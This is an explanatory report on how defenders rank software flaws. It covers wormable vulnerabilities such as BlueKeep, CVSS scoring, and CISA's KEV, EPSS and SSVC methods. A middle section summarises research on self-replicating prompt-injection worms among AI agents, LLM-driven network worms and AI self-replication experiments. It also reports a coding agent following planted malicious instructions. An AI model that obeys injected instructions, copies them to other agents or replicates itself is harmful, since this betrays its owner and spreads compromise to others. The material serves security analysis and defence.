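### BlueKeep and what the label predicts

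Two years later Microsoft expected BlueKeep to follow the same course. It published patches even for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported, and thought it "highly likely" that criminals would add an exploit for the flaw to their malware. Two weeks after the patch, Microsoft (2019) issued a reminder that gave the WannaCry dates and cited reports that nearly a million computers on the public internet were still vulnerable. It conceded that an attack might never come but advised against betting on that.

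The attack that came in the autumn was small. On 6 September, an exploit for BlueKeep appeared in Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing security. On 2 November, the researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that a decoy computer he had set up to attract attackers was crashing. Microsoft (2019) investigated with him and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, and found that people were using the Metasploit exploit to install coin miners, programs that use someone else's computer to make cryptocurrency. The exploit was unstable and often crashed its target. Patch Day Alert's later retrospective, *BlueKeep*, says the feared worm "never fully came".

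Nobody has shown why no BlueKeep worm appeared. Criminals had a public exploit to work from starting in September, which counts against the early theory, in Dark Reading's *BlueKeep Exploits Appear as Security Firms Continue to Worry About Cyberattack*, that they were held back by the lack of one. The security researcher Jake Williams guessed that enough people had patched, or that the exploit was too unreliable for a worm to take off (quoted in Nexus Decode's *BlueKeep attacks are happening, but it's not a worm*, 2019). Either would lower K. If enough people had patched, the warning helped to prevent a worm, which makes the label look worse than it was.

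The label "wormable" predicts that an attack, if there is one, can spread without human help and may leave little time to respond. It is much weaker evidence that anyone will write the worm. The famous cases don't show how likely that is either, because people remember Slammer and WannaCry and forget the wormable flaws that never led to a worm.

A flaw that is unlikely to cause harm can still deserve a high rank if the harm would be large. Suppose a wormable flaw has a 5% chance of leading to an outbreak that would cost a company $10 million, and another flaw has a 50% chance of leading to a $500,000 theft. The expected losses are $500,000 and $250,000, so the company should patch the wormable flaw first, even though the outbreak probably won't happen. These figures are invented, but Microsoft's advice on BlueKeep makes sense for the same kind of reason.

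BlueKeep also showed that attackers can hit many machines without a worm. Hutchins assumed that someone was feeding a list of vulnerable addresses to a server, which then attacked each one. That is slower than a worm and easier to interrupt, but it costs the attacker little per victim. (The newest version of CVSS has an optional metric, Automatable, for this broader property.)

### Ordinary jailbreaks need people to spread them

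A jailbreak of a chatbot usually meets some of the five conditions, since anyone with an account can reach the model and a good jailbreak works reliably. But it fails the third because each new user has to paste in the prompt, as people did with DAN.

The number of people who know a jailbreak might well follow an S-shaped curve, as rumours sometimes do. K would then depend on human curiosity, and the developer could block the jailbreak for everyone at once by changing the safeguards. "Wormable" is the wrong word for a popular jailbreak, because a jailbreak never spreads by itself. The BlueKeep attacks, which used a list of addresses, are a closer comparison, since one person with a script can use the same jailbreak thousands of times with little effort.

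### Prompts that copy themselves

The comparison works better for agents, which are models with tools that let them read email, edit files or run programs with little supervision. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a message or a document. Unlike the user of an ordinary jailbreak, the agent's owner is a victim. The instructions become a worm if they also make the agent copy them to places where other agents will read them.

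Researchers first demonstrated such worms in 2024. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security failures in automated trading, summarises three of them. Morris II spread through AI email assistants and leaked data. Prompt Infection spread between agents in one system. In Agent Smith, a single image spread a jailbreak exponentially to almost all of a simulated population of up to one million agents.

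Work in 2026 has moved closer to products that people use. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a worm in a widely used agent framework that started from one message and infected every new agent it reached. The experiments ran on a closed testbed, but the researchers also surveyed public configurations and found that none had switched on the controls that would have broken the cycle of infection. In May, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) described a worm that could spread between agent frameworks without human involvement.

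A worm that Håkon Måløy built for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Word spreads less automatically. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that hidden instructions in one document get Copilot to copy them into the next, but only when a person uses the first document as a source. This fails the third condition, so the worm can spread only as fast as office workers reuse files. That may still be fast enough to matter. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, two attempts to fix it failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days, while the problem was still unfixed.

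GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, produced self-replicating prompt injections in simulated tests without a human designing them. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. In its examples, agents copied the injected instructions into their own emails and files, as Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation.

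The least alarming results come from *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL. They searched for text that would spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under conditions that favoured the attacker. In a simplified test, their best candidate spread one step about 60% of the time with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 5% of the time with GPT-5.4, and failed with Claude Haiku 4.5. They found nothing that spread reliably and judged a very powerful "mind virus" on the open internet very unlikely for now.

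Under the epidemic model's threshold, a 5% success rate lets an outbreak grow only if an infected agent reaches more than 20 others on average. At 60%, reaching two is enough. A post on a busy network could easily reach more than 20 agents, so even a 5% rate is not safe in itself. The researchers did not test whether the text would survive several steps of transmission.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that no patch can remove this vulnerability, because this kind of worm exploits the ability to follow instructions, which is what makes agents useful. That is probably true, but defenders can stop an outbreak without removing the flaw if they get each infected agent to infect fewer than one other on average. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, a one-paragraph warning to the agents reduced the spread to nearly zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between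 Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). Attackers may learn to write worms that get past such a warning.

#### Worms that use a model to break in

News reports also use "AI worm" for malware that uses a language model to attack ordinary software. Researchers in Toronto and Cambridge built one and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with various known weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that it spread to an average of about 20 of them over seven days. The worm ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have switched it off.

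Slammer would have covered such a network almost at once if every machine had the flaw it exploited, and would not have spread otherwise. The new worm is slow, and only 44% of its attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, but it can use a different weakness on each machine. If such worms become practical, a flaw on only a few machines could help one spread, so defenders would have less reason to single out flaws that are wormable on their own.

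Other experiments have tested whether a model can copy itself to a new machine. Palisade Research, a security laboratory, found that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, although the target computers had weak defences and the agents knew which machines to attack (The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*). In October 2026 Anthropic reported that small models could set themselves up on cheap devices, but only a very large model, running elsewhere, could manage the spread from one device to another. Tom's Hardware concluded that the threat was not yet practical (*Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*).

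#### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Attackers already use some of the parts of a worm. Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found hidden prompt injections in 506 Moltbook posts, or 2.6% of those they sampled, according to *The rise of Moltbook*. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* described a file on a customer's computer with instructions meant to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, install malicious software. When the security firm Forever tested the file, Codex followed the instructions more than 90% of the time. The article doesn't indicate that the file copied itself.

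As of late October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a self-replicating prompt spreading among agents outside a test. An outbreak might be harder to notice than the Slammer worm, which sent so much random traffic that researchers could measure it by watching unused internet addresses. A prompt that spreads through private emails and documents would not produce that traffic, so the companies that run the agents or the models would probably see it first.

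## How CVSS scores severity and what it leaves out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used scale for ranking flaws, rates severity from 0 to 10. Log4Shell, for example, scores 10.0. CVSS accounts for the reach of a class break or a worm only indirectly.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, owns and maintains CVSS. A working group of volunteers from companies, universities and government agencies designs each version, the first of which came out in 2004. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, a card-payment standard adopted CVSS in 2007 and required merchants to show that none of their computers had a flaw with a score of 4.0 or more.

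### Base, threat and environmental metrics

Three groups of metrics affect the score. The base metrics describe the flaw, including whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet. They stay the same over time and for every user, so the software's maker or a public database can fill them in once. The threat metrics, called temporal metrics before version 4.0, cover what changes over time, mainly whether anyone has written or used an exploit. The environmental metrics describe one organisation's circumstances. A company might lower the score of a flaw on an isolated test machine but not on the server that holds its customers' addresses.

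FIRST recommends using all three groups, but vendors and database operators typically publish only base scores because they don't know what is on each customer's network. So a score in a news report is usually a base score.

In version 3.1, the temporal metrics make little difference to the score. They multiply the base score by three factors, one of which reflects how developed and available exploits are. That factor ranges from 0.91, when no exploit code is available, to 1, when reliable tools are widely available or a worm is already using the flaw. If the other two factors are 1, a flaw with a base score of 10.0 gets 9.1 while an exploit is only theoretical and 10.0 once a worm is spreading.

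### The version 3.1 base score

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023, but version 3.1 is easier to follow because its scores come from a short set of equations. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Seven have numerical weights, and the eighth, Scope, determines which equations apply.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
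| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches a system under separate security control | Unchanged, Changed |
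| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the system out of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The scope changes, for example, when an attacker inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) can delete files on the real computer that runs it. The weights for Low and High privileges then rise to 0.68 and 0.50.

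For the last three metrics, the analyst counts only what the attacker gains. If the attacker could already read a file and the flaw also lets him change it, the analyst scores only the loss of integrity. Anthropic's tests on Fable 5 used a similar idea, but their baseline was other models, while the CVSS baseline is the access the attacker had before the exploit.

The first equation combines the three kinds of loss into an impact sub-score, ISS:

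ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

One High loss gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each further loss adds less. The impact is then

- 6.42 × ISS, if the scope is unchanged
- 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, if the scope is changed

The ease of attack is a product of four weights and a constant:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope is changed. The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

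### Log4Shell and Heartbleed

Log4Shell has the worst value on all eight metrics. An attacker anywhere on the internet could exploit it without an account or anyone's help, take full control of the program and go on to affect other systems.

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free component that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A vulnerable server would reply to a certain malformed message with part of the contents of its memory. *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, notes that these replies could include private keys, the secrets on which a site's encryption depends. Heartbleed was as easy to exploit as Log4Shell, but the metrics listed in Vulners' *CVE-2014-0160* show a high loss of confidentiality, no other loss, and unchanged scope.

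| Step | Log4Shell | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| ISS | 0.915 | 0.560 |
| Impact | 6.048 | 3.595 |
| Sum | 9.935 | 7.482 |
| After multiplying by 1.08 for changed scope | 10.730 | does not apply |
| Base score | 10.0 | 7.5 |

Heartbleed scored 5.0 under version 2, a medium rating, according to *CVE-2014-0160* (2014) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Version 2 reserved its top confidentiality rating for flaws that exposed everything on a system, and Heartbleed leaked memory a piece at a time. Version 3.1 also allows a High rating when an attacker gets only some of the information but the loss is direct and serious. One of FIRST's examples is the theft of a web server's private keys. With a Low confidentiality rating, Heartbleed would score 5.3 under version 3.1, so nearly all of the increase comes from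 the new definition of High.

### A hundred devices or a hundred million

None of these equations has a term for the number of systems with the flaw. FIRST treats the number of customers who use a product, financial losses and threats to life as outside the scope of CVSS.

A CVSS score doesn't depend on how many systems have the flaw. Heartbleed scores 7.5, and more than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable to it in June 2014, over two months after its disclosure. A similar leak in a hundred internet-connected greenhouse controllers sold by a small firm would also score 7.5. The version 3.1 guide contains a comparable invented case, a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends a simple request. It has the same metric values and score as Heartbleed, and the analyst doesn't need to know how many such servers exist.

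The number of affected products doesn't change the score either. For a flaw in a shared component such as Log4j, the analyst assumes a reasonable worst case for how other programs use the component. Log4Shell would still have scored 10.0 if it had affected 35 packages instead of the 35,000 that Google's engineers counted. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the maker of each product should work out a separate score, which can be 0 if the product never uses the faulty part. This corrects the score for a product that isn't at risk, but no step in the process counts how many products are affected.

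CVSS has good reasons to leave out the number of vulnerable systems. A hospital deciding what to patch first cares mostly about its own machines, and the damage from a break-in there doesn't depend on how many other hospitals use the same software. The number is also hard to determine, as Log4Shell showed, and it falls as owners install patches.

But a government agency or a software maker with millions of customers needs to know the number. Herley's work on the economics of attacks suggests that even the hospital should care, because criminals have more reason to build tools for a flaw they can exploit many times.

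### Indirect measures of scale

Four of the base metrics are partial proxies for scale. FIRST gives network access a high weight because more people can attack a device over a network than can physically touch it, but this accounts for the number of potential attackers rather than the number of victims.

The other three affect c, the effort each further victim takes. If complexity is low, the attacker can expect the exploit to work repeatedly. If the exploit requires no privileges, he doesn't need a password for each target, and if it requires no user interaction, he doesn't have to trick anyone.

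Together the four metrics cover most of the conditions for a worm, but a worm also needs many reachable targets, and the base score doesn't measure how many there are.

The next table starts with a flaw that has unchanged scope and a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, then changes one metric at a time.

| Condition | Base score |
|---|---|
| Works over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction | 9.8 |
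| Another person has to do something | 8.8 |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 8.8 |
| Success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 8.1 |
| The attacker needs an administrator's account | 7.2 |
| The attacker has to touch the device | 6.8 |

An attacker can't hit many devices with a flaw that requires touching each one, yet that flaw scores only three points less than one that can be exploited across the internet. Exploitability can contribute at most 3.9 points to a CVSS score, while impact can contribute about 6.

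This can produce odd rankings. The version 3.1 guide compares the leaking web server with an operating system that reveals the administrator's password to any ordinary user who logs in. The operating system flaw scores 7.8, because the user can immediately log in as the administrator and do anything. The web server flaw scores 7.5, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to enter the password. But an attacker can try the web server flaw on every such server on the internet, and the operating system flaw only on a machine he can already use.

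These four metrics would hardly distinguish one jailbreak from another. People reach a chatbot over the internet, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) generally doesn't count an account that anyone can create as a required privilege. A prompt that any user can paste in would get the most severe value on all four metrics, whether it unblocked one kind of request or all of them.

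### Ranking by comparison in version 4.0

In version 4.0, FIRST replaced the equations with a ranking based on experts' comparisons. It also removed the Scope metric, and analysts now rate damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers circumstances such as timing, while Attack Complexity covers only the defences an attacker has to get around.

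The base, threat and environmental metrics allow about 15 million combinations, which FIRST calls vectors. No expert could rank them all, so the working group proceeded in five steps:

1. It sorted the vectors into 270 sets, each with vectors of similar severity.
2. Experts compared the sets with one another and judged which was more severe.
3. The group turned these judgements into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players from the results of their games. A larger gap in points between two sets means that an expert is more likely to agree on which is worse.
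4. Five of the group's more than 30 members marked where the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical should lie, and the group took the average.
5. It fitted the sets in each band to the available scores, then added small adjustments for differences between vectors in the same set.

This procedure shows that the scores record expert opinion. It also gives five volunteers a lot of influence, because their choices decide whether a borderline flaw is rated high or critical.

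The new ranking reverses the odd order above. Mend.io's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), an entry in a security company's database, gives Heartbleed 8.7 under version 4.0, and FIRST's new guide gives the operating-system flaw 8.5. Experts who compared whole cases apparently gave more weight to remote access than the old formula did.

Version 4.0 also gives threat information more influence. Leaving the threat metric blank has the same effect on the score as reporting that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, so evidence that no exploit exists can only lower the score. FIRST asks publishers to label a score "CVSS-B" if it uses only base metrics, and to add a T if it includes threat information and an E if it includes environmental information.

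### "Automatable" and "Value Density"

Version 4.0 has six optional supplemental metrics, and two of them concern scale. FIRST defines Automatable by the question "Can an attacker automate exploitation events for this vulnerability across multiple targets?" The answer is yes if attackers can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. FIRST gives a "wormable" vulnerability as an example but doesn't define the word there.

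Automatable is therefore the broader category, as Heartbleed shows. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marks it as automatable in an assessment reproduced by GCVE (2014), a public vulnerability database. The assessment uses SSVC, a decision method separate from CVSS that also has an item called Automatable. A script can send the malformed message to one server after another. But Heartbleed only lets an attacker read a server's memory, not run code on it, so a worm could not spread through this flaw alone.

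Value Density describes how much an attacker gains control of by exploiting a flaw once. It is "diffuse" for a flaw in one person's email program and "concentrated" for a flaw in a central email server. Defenders need both metrics to recognise the danger of an automatable flaw with diffuse value, since a script that takes a little from each of a million people can do more harm than a break-in at one rich target. Neither metric includes the number of vulnerable systems, so defenders must find that elsewhere.

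The supplemental metrics can't change the score. FIRST lets each organisation decide how much importance to give them, and a software maker can leave them blank. Two flaws with identical base metrics can have the same score, and so rank equally, even if attackers can find vulnerable devices automatically for one but have to search by hand for the other.

### Doubts about the formula

In 2021, Jonathan Spring and others criticised CVSS for doing arithmetic with labels that only give an order. High is worse than Low, but the labels don't show by how much. Yet CVSS weights a High loss at 0.56 and a Low one at 0.22, which treats High as about two and a half times as bad. The critics also objected that FIRST had not justified the formula.

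FIRST's account of how it arrived at the version 3.1 formula largely supports them. The working group assigned real vulnerabilities to severity bands, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores matched those bands. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a flaw that belonged in the high band could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The formula uses the constant 8.22 and a fifteenth power because they make the scores fit the bands.

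In version 3.0, this kind of fitting meant that changing a loss of confidentiality from Low to High could lower an environmental score, in one example from 5.6 to 5.5. FIRST fixed this in version 3.1 by reducing an exponent from 15 to 13 and adding a constant chosen to change as few other scores as possible.

In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues tested whether the CVSS formula agrees with its maintainers' opinions by comparing its scores with those of the closest scoring systems that fully matched those opinions. A draft, *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, reported an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40.

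This close match counters the criticism that the formula produces arbitrary scores. But several of the study's authors belong to the group that maintains CVSS, and the study can't show whether the group's opinions are right, because there is no independent measure of severity to check them against.

*CVSS v4*, an implementation by the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, avoids some of the arithmetic by returning a severity band from low to critical instead of a numerical score.

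### Why analysts disagree

Scores also depend on the analyst's judgement. An analyst scoring the web server that reveals its administrator's password might assume that an attacker will find somewhere to use the password, and therefore rate all three losses High. This would raise the score from 7.5 to 9.8. FIRST tells analysts to stop at an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, but two analysts may not be equally confident.

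Some of the rules are also easy to get wrong. Flashpoint, a security company, objects that version 3 classes an attack through a malicious PDF file as Local even if the attacker is not a local user. If such a file causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the flaw scores 7.8. An analyst who chooses Network because the file came over the internet will get 8.8.

FIRST itself appears to have made a mistake in its version 4.0 guide. The text for the web server example describes only a loss of confidentiality, but the metric values below it record a loss of availability instead. These cases show how analysts can arrive at different scores for the same flaw, though not how often they do.

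### Severity and risk

Another objection is that high scores don't identify the flaws that attackers will exploit. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested this in 2014 with a case-control study, a method from medicine that compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Their cases were vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. They found that patching a flaw only because it had a high CVSS score was about as effective as picking flaws at random. The study predates version 3, so its results don't apply directly to the newer formulas. Massacci later joined the group that designed version 4.0.

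FIRST replies to such criticism that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Severity depends on how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much that would damage the system. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the affected organisation would lose. By that definition, BlueKeep was severe even though the feared worm never appeared, and failing to predict attacks is not a fault in the score.

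The reply is fair as a definition, but it doesn't help people who use the score to decide what to patch. Phoenix Security's *CVSS V4, what's new* lists complaints about version 3.1, including the use of the base score as the main input to risk analysis. It also notes that software makers often publish scores of 7.0 or higher, which leaves a security team with many flaws that seem similarly urgent. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* reported that people were still misusing the scoring rules twenty years after the first version.

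Official rules have encouraged people to assess risk by CVSS score alone. The card-payment standard set the same threshold of 4.0 for every merchant, whether or not anyone was exploiting the flaw. FIRST warns against this use of the score in its guide, but also cites the standard there as a sign of how widely CVSS is used.

FIRST considers a version 4.0 score "much closer" to risk when it includes threat and environmental information. To produce such a score, an organisation needs an up-to-date inventory of its machines and reliable data on which flaws attackers are using, for example from KEV, CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

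## How defenders decide what to fix first

Security teams can't fix every flaw with a high score, and the number of new flaws is growing. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, counted 39,917 CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, and 16,255 in the first three months of 2026. The daily average rose from 138 to 181, which amounts to going from about 50,000 a year to 66,000. (Both counts include a few per cent that the catalogue's operators rejected.)

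AI probably accounts for some of the increase. Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring of CISA wrote that AI was "vastly increasing the pace" at which people discover flaws, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. They gave no figure, so it is unclear how much of the backlog is due to AI.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, though estimates of that share vary. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports signs of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws in a typical month, or roughly 5% of the 239,000 that had a CVSS score. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, KEV, gives a much lower figure. Of the 39,917 CVEs from 2025, CISA had listed 92 within 30 days of publication and added 40 more over the next 180 days, for a total of 0.3%. Empirical Security's count covers flaws of any age and any recorded attack activity,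 while CISA lists a flaw only after checking the evidence.

Organisations struggle to fix even the flaws on CISA's list. Butera and Spring cited an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

A team that can fix only a fraction of its flaws needs to know which ones attackers will use and how much damage an attack would do. Three methods are meant to provide information that a severity score leaves out.

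### KEV: flaws that attackers have used

CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in 2021. By early December 2026 it had 1,814 entries with a deadline for repair, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. A flaw has to meet three conditions, which CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out:

- It has a CVE identifier.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack.
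- There is something clear for the owner to do about it, such as installing an update.

Failed attacks count too, including attacks on decoy computers. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and published exploits don't count. If the catalogue had existed in 2019, BlueKeep would not have qualified in September, when a public exploit appeared, but it could have in November, when someone used that exploit on Kevin Beaumont's decoy.

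CISA gets its evidence from security companies, researchers, other governments, its own work on break-ins and a daily search of public sources. CISA's *BOD 22-01* explains that its analysts accept a software maker's word that attackers are exploiting its product, but trace press reports back to their original source. If they still have doubts, they keep the flaw off the list and wait for more evidence. A listing is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe.

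The catalogue's main weakness is that CISA can list a flaw only after attackers have used it. CISA aims to list it within 24 hours of learning of an attack, which is far too slow for a worm like Slammer. Ordinary attackers can be quick too. By CISA's older figures, they had used 42% of the known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. The third condition for listing also excludes flaws that have no remedy yet, which may be the ones that worry defenders most.

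### EPSS: the probability of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE a probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new scores every day. The first version, from 2019, used 16 variables so that people could run it in a spreadsheet. Later versions use machine learning, and the third had about 1,500 variables. FIRST began publishing scores from a fifth version in June 2026.

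The people who built EPSS judge any rule for choosing flaws by three measures:

- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects.
- Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.
- Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects.

Fixing every flaw gives a team perfect coverage but very low efficiency, and fixing only one flaw does the reverse if the team guesses right. A fair comparison therefore has to hold one measure constant. The table holds coverage constant, using figures from *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the paper on the third version, and from Empirical Security's post on the fourth.

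| Rule | Coverage | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Third version: fix everything with CVSS 7.0 or more | 82.1% | 58.1% |
| Third version: fix everything with EPSS 0.088 or more | 82% | 7.3% |
| Fourth version: fix everything with CVSS 7.0 or more | 74.6% | 50.7% |
| Fourth version: EPSS threshold with similar coverage | about 75% | 6% |

In the more recent comparison, a team following the CVSS rule would have to fix about 121,000 flaws, of which attackers were exploiting 6%. With EPSS, it would fix about 14,000, of which attackers were exploiting 47%. Most flaws have a far smaller chance of exploitation than the roughly 9% needed to meet the EPSS threshold of 0.088, so the threshold is stricter than it may look.

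These results come from people who helped create EPSS, and Empirical Security sells support for it. The researchers Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a separate test with a different measure of success. They took each flaw's scores 30 days after its publication, selected the top 5% under each system, and checked which of those flaws CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

The EPSS shortlist for 2025 included 16 of the 40 flaws that CISA later listed, and the CVSS shortlist included 5. For the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS shortlist included 4 of 11 and the EPSS shortlist included 3. The 2026 result is close to meaningless because 11 cases are very few and CVSS scores are so often tied. In that quarter, 1,434 flaws were tied at exactly 9.8 for 589 places on the CVSS shortlist. The researchers broke the tie by publication date, but other choices among the tied flaws could have put anywhere from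 1 to 5 of the 11 on the shortlist. In the 2025 test, the CVSS shortlist could not have included more than 9 of the 40 however the ties were broken, so the advantage of EPSS there doesn't depend on them.

Both systems missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed, 21 of 40 in the first test and 6 of 11 in the second. The tests were hard because they left out flaws already in KEV by day 30, which no longer needed a forecast. Still, a team that relied on either list would have overlooked many flaws that attackers went on to use.

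EPSS scores change as evidence comes in. For CVE-2025-68613, a flaw from December 2025, the estimated probability of exploitation was 3.5% a week after publication and 64% three weeks later. Over the same period, the CVSS score the researchers used fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because they switched to a different provider's rating. CISA added the flaw to KEV in March.

EPSS can't estimate what an attack would cost a particular organisation. In the earlier comparison, the wormable flaw was less likely to cause harm than the flaw that could lead to a theft, but its expected loss was twice as large. A company that ranked the two by probability alone would patch the wrong one first.

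### SSVC: an action instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which came out of CERT/CC, brings the owner's circumstances into the decision. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to an action. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* lists four questions, which a hospital with Log4Shell on the server for its patient records could answer like this:

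1. **Exploitation.** Is there no known exploit, a public one, or an active attack? Attackers were using Log4Shell within days of its disclosure, so the answer is "active".
2. **Automatable.** Can attackers automate the whole process, from finding targets to exploiting them? They can, because they only need to send text that the server will log.
3. **Technical impact.** Does the attacker get partial or total control of the software? Log4Shell let outsiders run their own code, so it is total.
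4. **Mission and well-being.** How badly would an attack affect the organisation's work and people's safety? For patient records the answer is "high".

These answers lead to Act, which means fixing the flaw as soon as possible and involving senior managers. If the same flaw is on a server that only displays the canteen menu, the last answer is "low" and the outcome can drop to Attend, which means fixing it sooner than usual. Track, the mildest outcome, means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle.

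The method avoids the arithmetic on labels that critics disliked in CVSS. Deciding which combination of answers leads to which action is still a matter of opinion, but a manager who disagrees can see exactly which branch to dispute.

An SSVC decision depends on accurate answers to its questions. CISA publishes answers to the technical ones, but the hospital has to work out what each of its servers does. Many organisations don't have an inventory detailed enough to show this, and Resilient Cyber notes that the published data is also incomplete. Severity scores can be missing too. In the Milan study, nearly 18% of the 2025 flaws still had no usable version 3 CVSS score 30 days after publication.

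### The federal deadlines of 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets patching rules for civilian agencies of the US government. Resilient Cyber described it as formally replacing CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC. The directive's text, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *prioritizing security updates based on risk*, shows that this description is half right.

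The directive revoked two earlier ones. Under CISA's *BOD 19-02*, from 2019, agencies had 15 days to fix a flaw rated critical under CVSS on a system connected to the internet, and 30 days to fix one rated high. Under BOD 22-01, from 2021, they had to fix anything in KEV, normally within two weeks, or within six months if the CVE identifier was from before 2021. So CISA had stopped relying on severity scores alone by 2021.

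CISA describes the new deadlines as "informed by" SSVC. CISA kept SSVC's questions about automation and technical impact, and reduced the question about exploitation to whether the flaw is in KEV. It replaced the question about the agency's mission with one about whether the public can reach the machine over the internet. The table condenses the 16 combinations of answers in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

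| | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not automatable, total control | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

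"Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an intruder has already got in. The time limit starts when the agency finds the flaw on a machine or when CISA adds it to KEV, whichever comes first. An agency can gain time by taking the machine off the internet, which moves it to a different column.

Reuse counts for much more here than it does in a CVSS score. Making a flaw automatable, with nothing else changed, shortens the deadline in six of eight cases, while going from partial to total control shortens it in only four. Heartbleed, for example, has a CVSS score of 7.5, so it would have had a 30-day deadline under the 2019 rules. CISA marks it as automatable, so on a public web server the new deadline would be at most 14 days, and three once the flaw was in KEV.

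The table offers less protection against worms that spread inside a network. EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry, worked automatically and gave total control. An agency would have 60 days to install the patch if the public couldn't reach the machine and the flaw wasn't yet in KEV. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. CISA could have shortened the deadline to three days if it had learned of attacks in the meantime, but the leak of the exploit in April would not have been enough.

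CISA acknowledges that the directive concentrates on the edge of the network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), CISA's reason is that intruders who are already inside mostly rely on valid passwords and badly chosen settings, which patches don't address. That may be true of most intruders, but WannaCry spread inside networks through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

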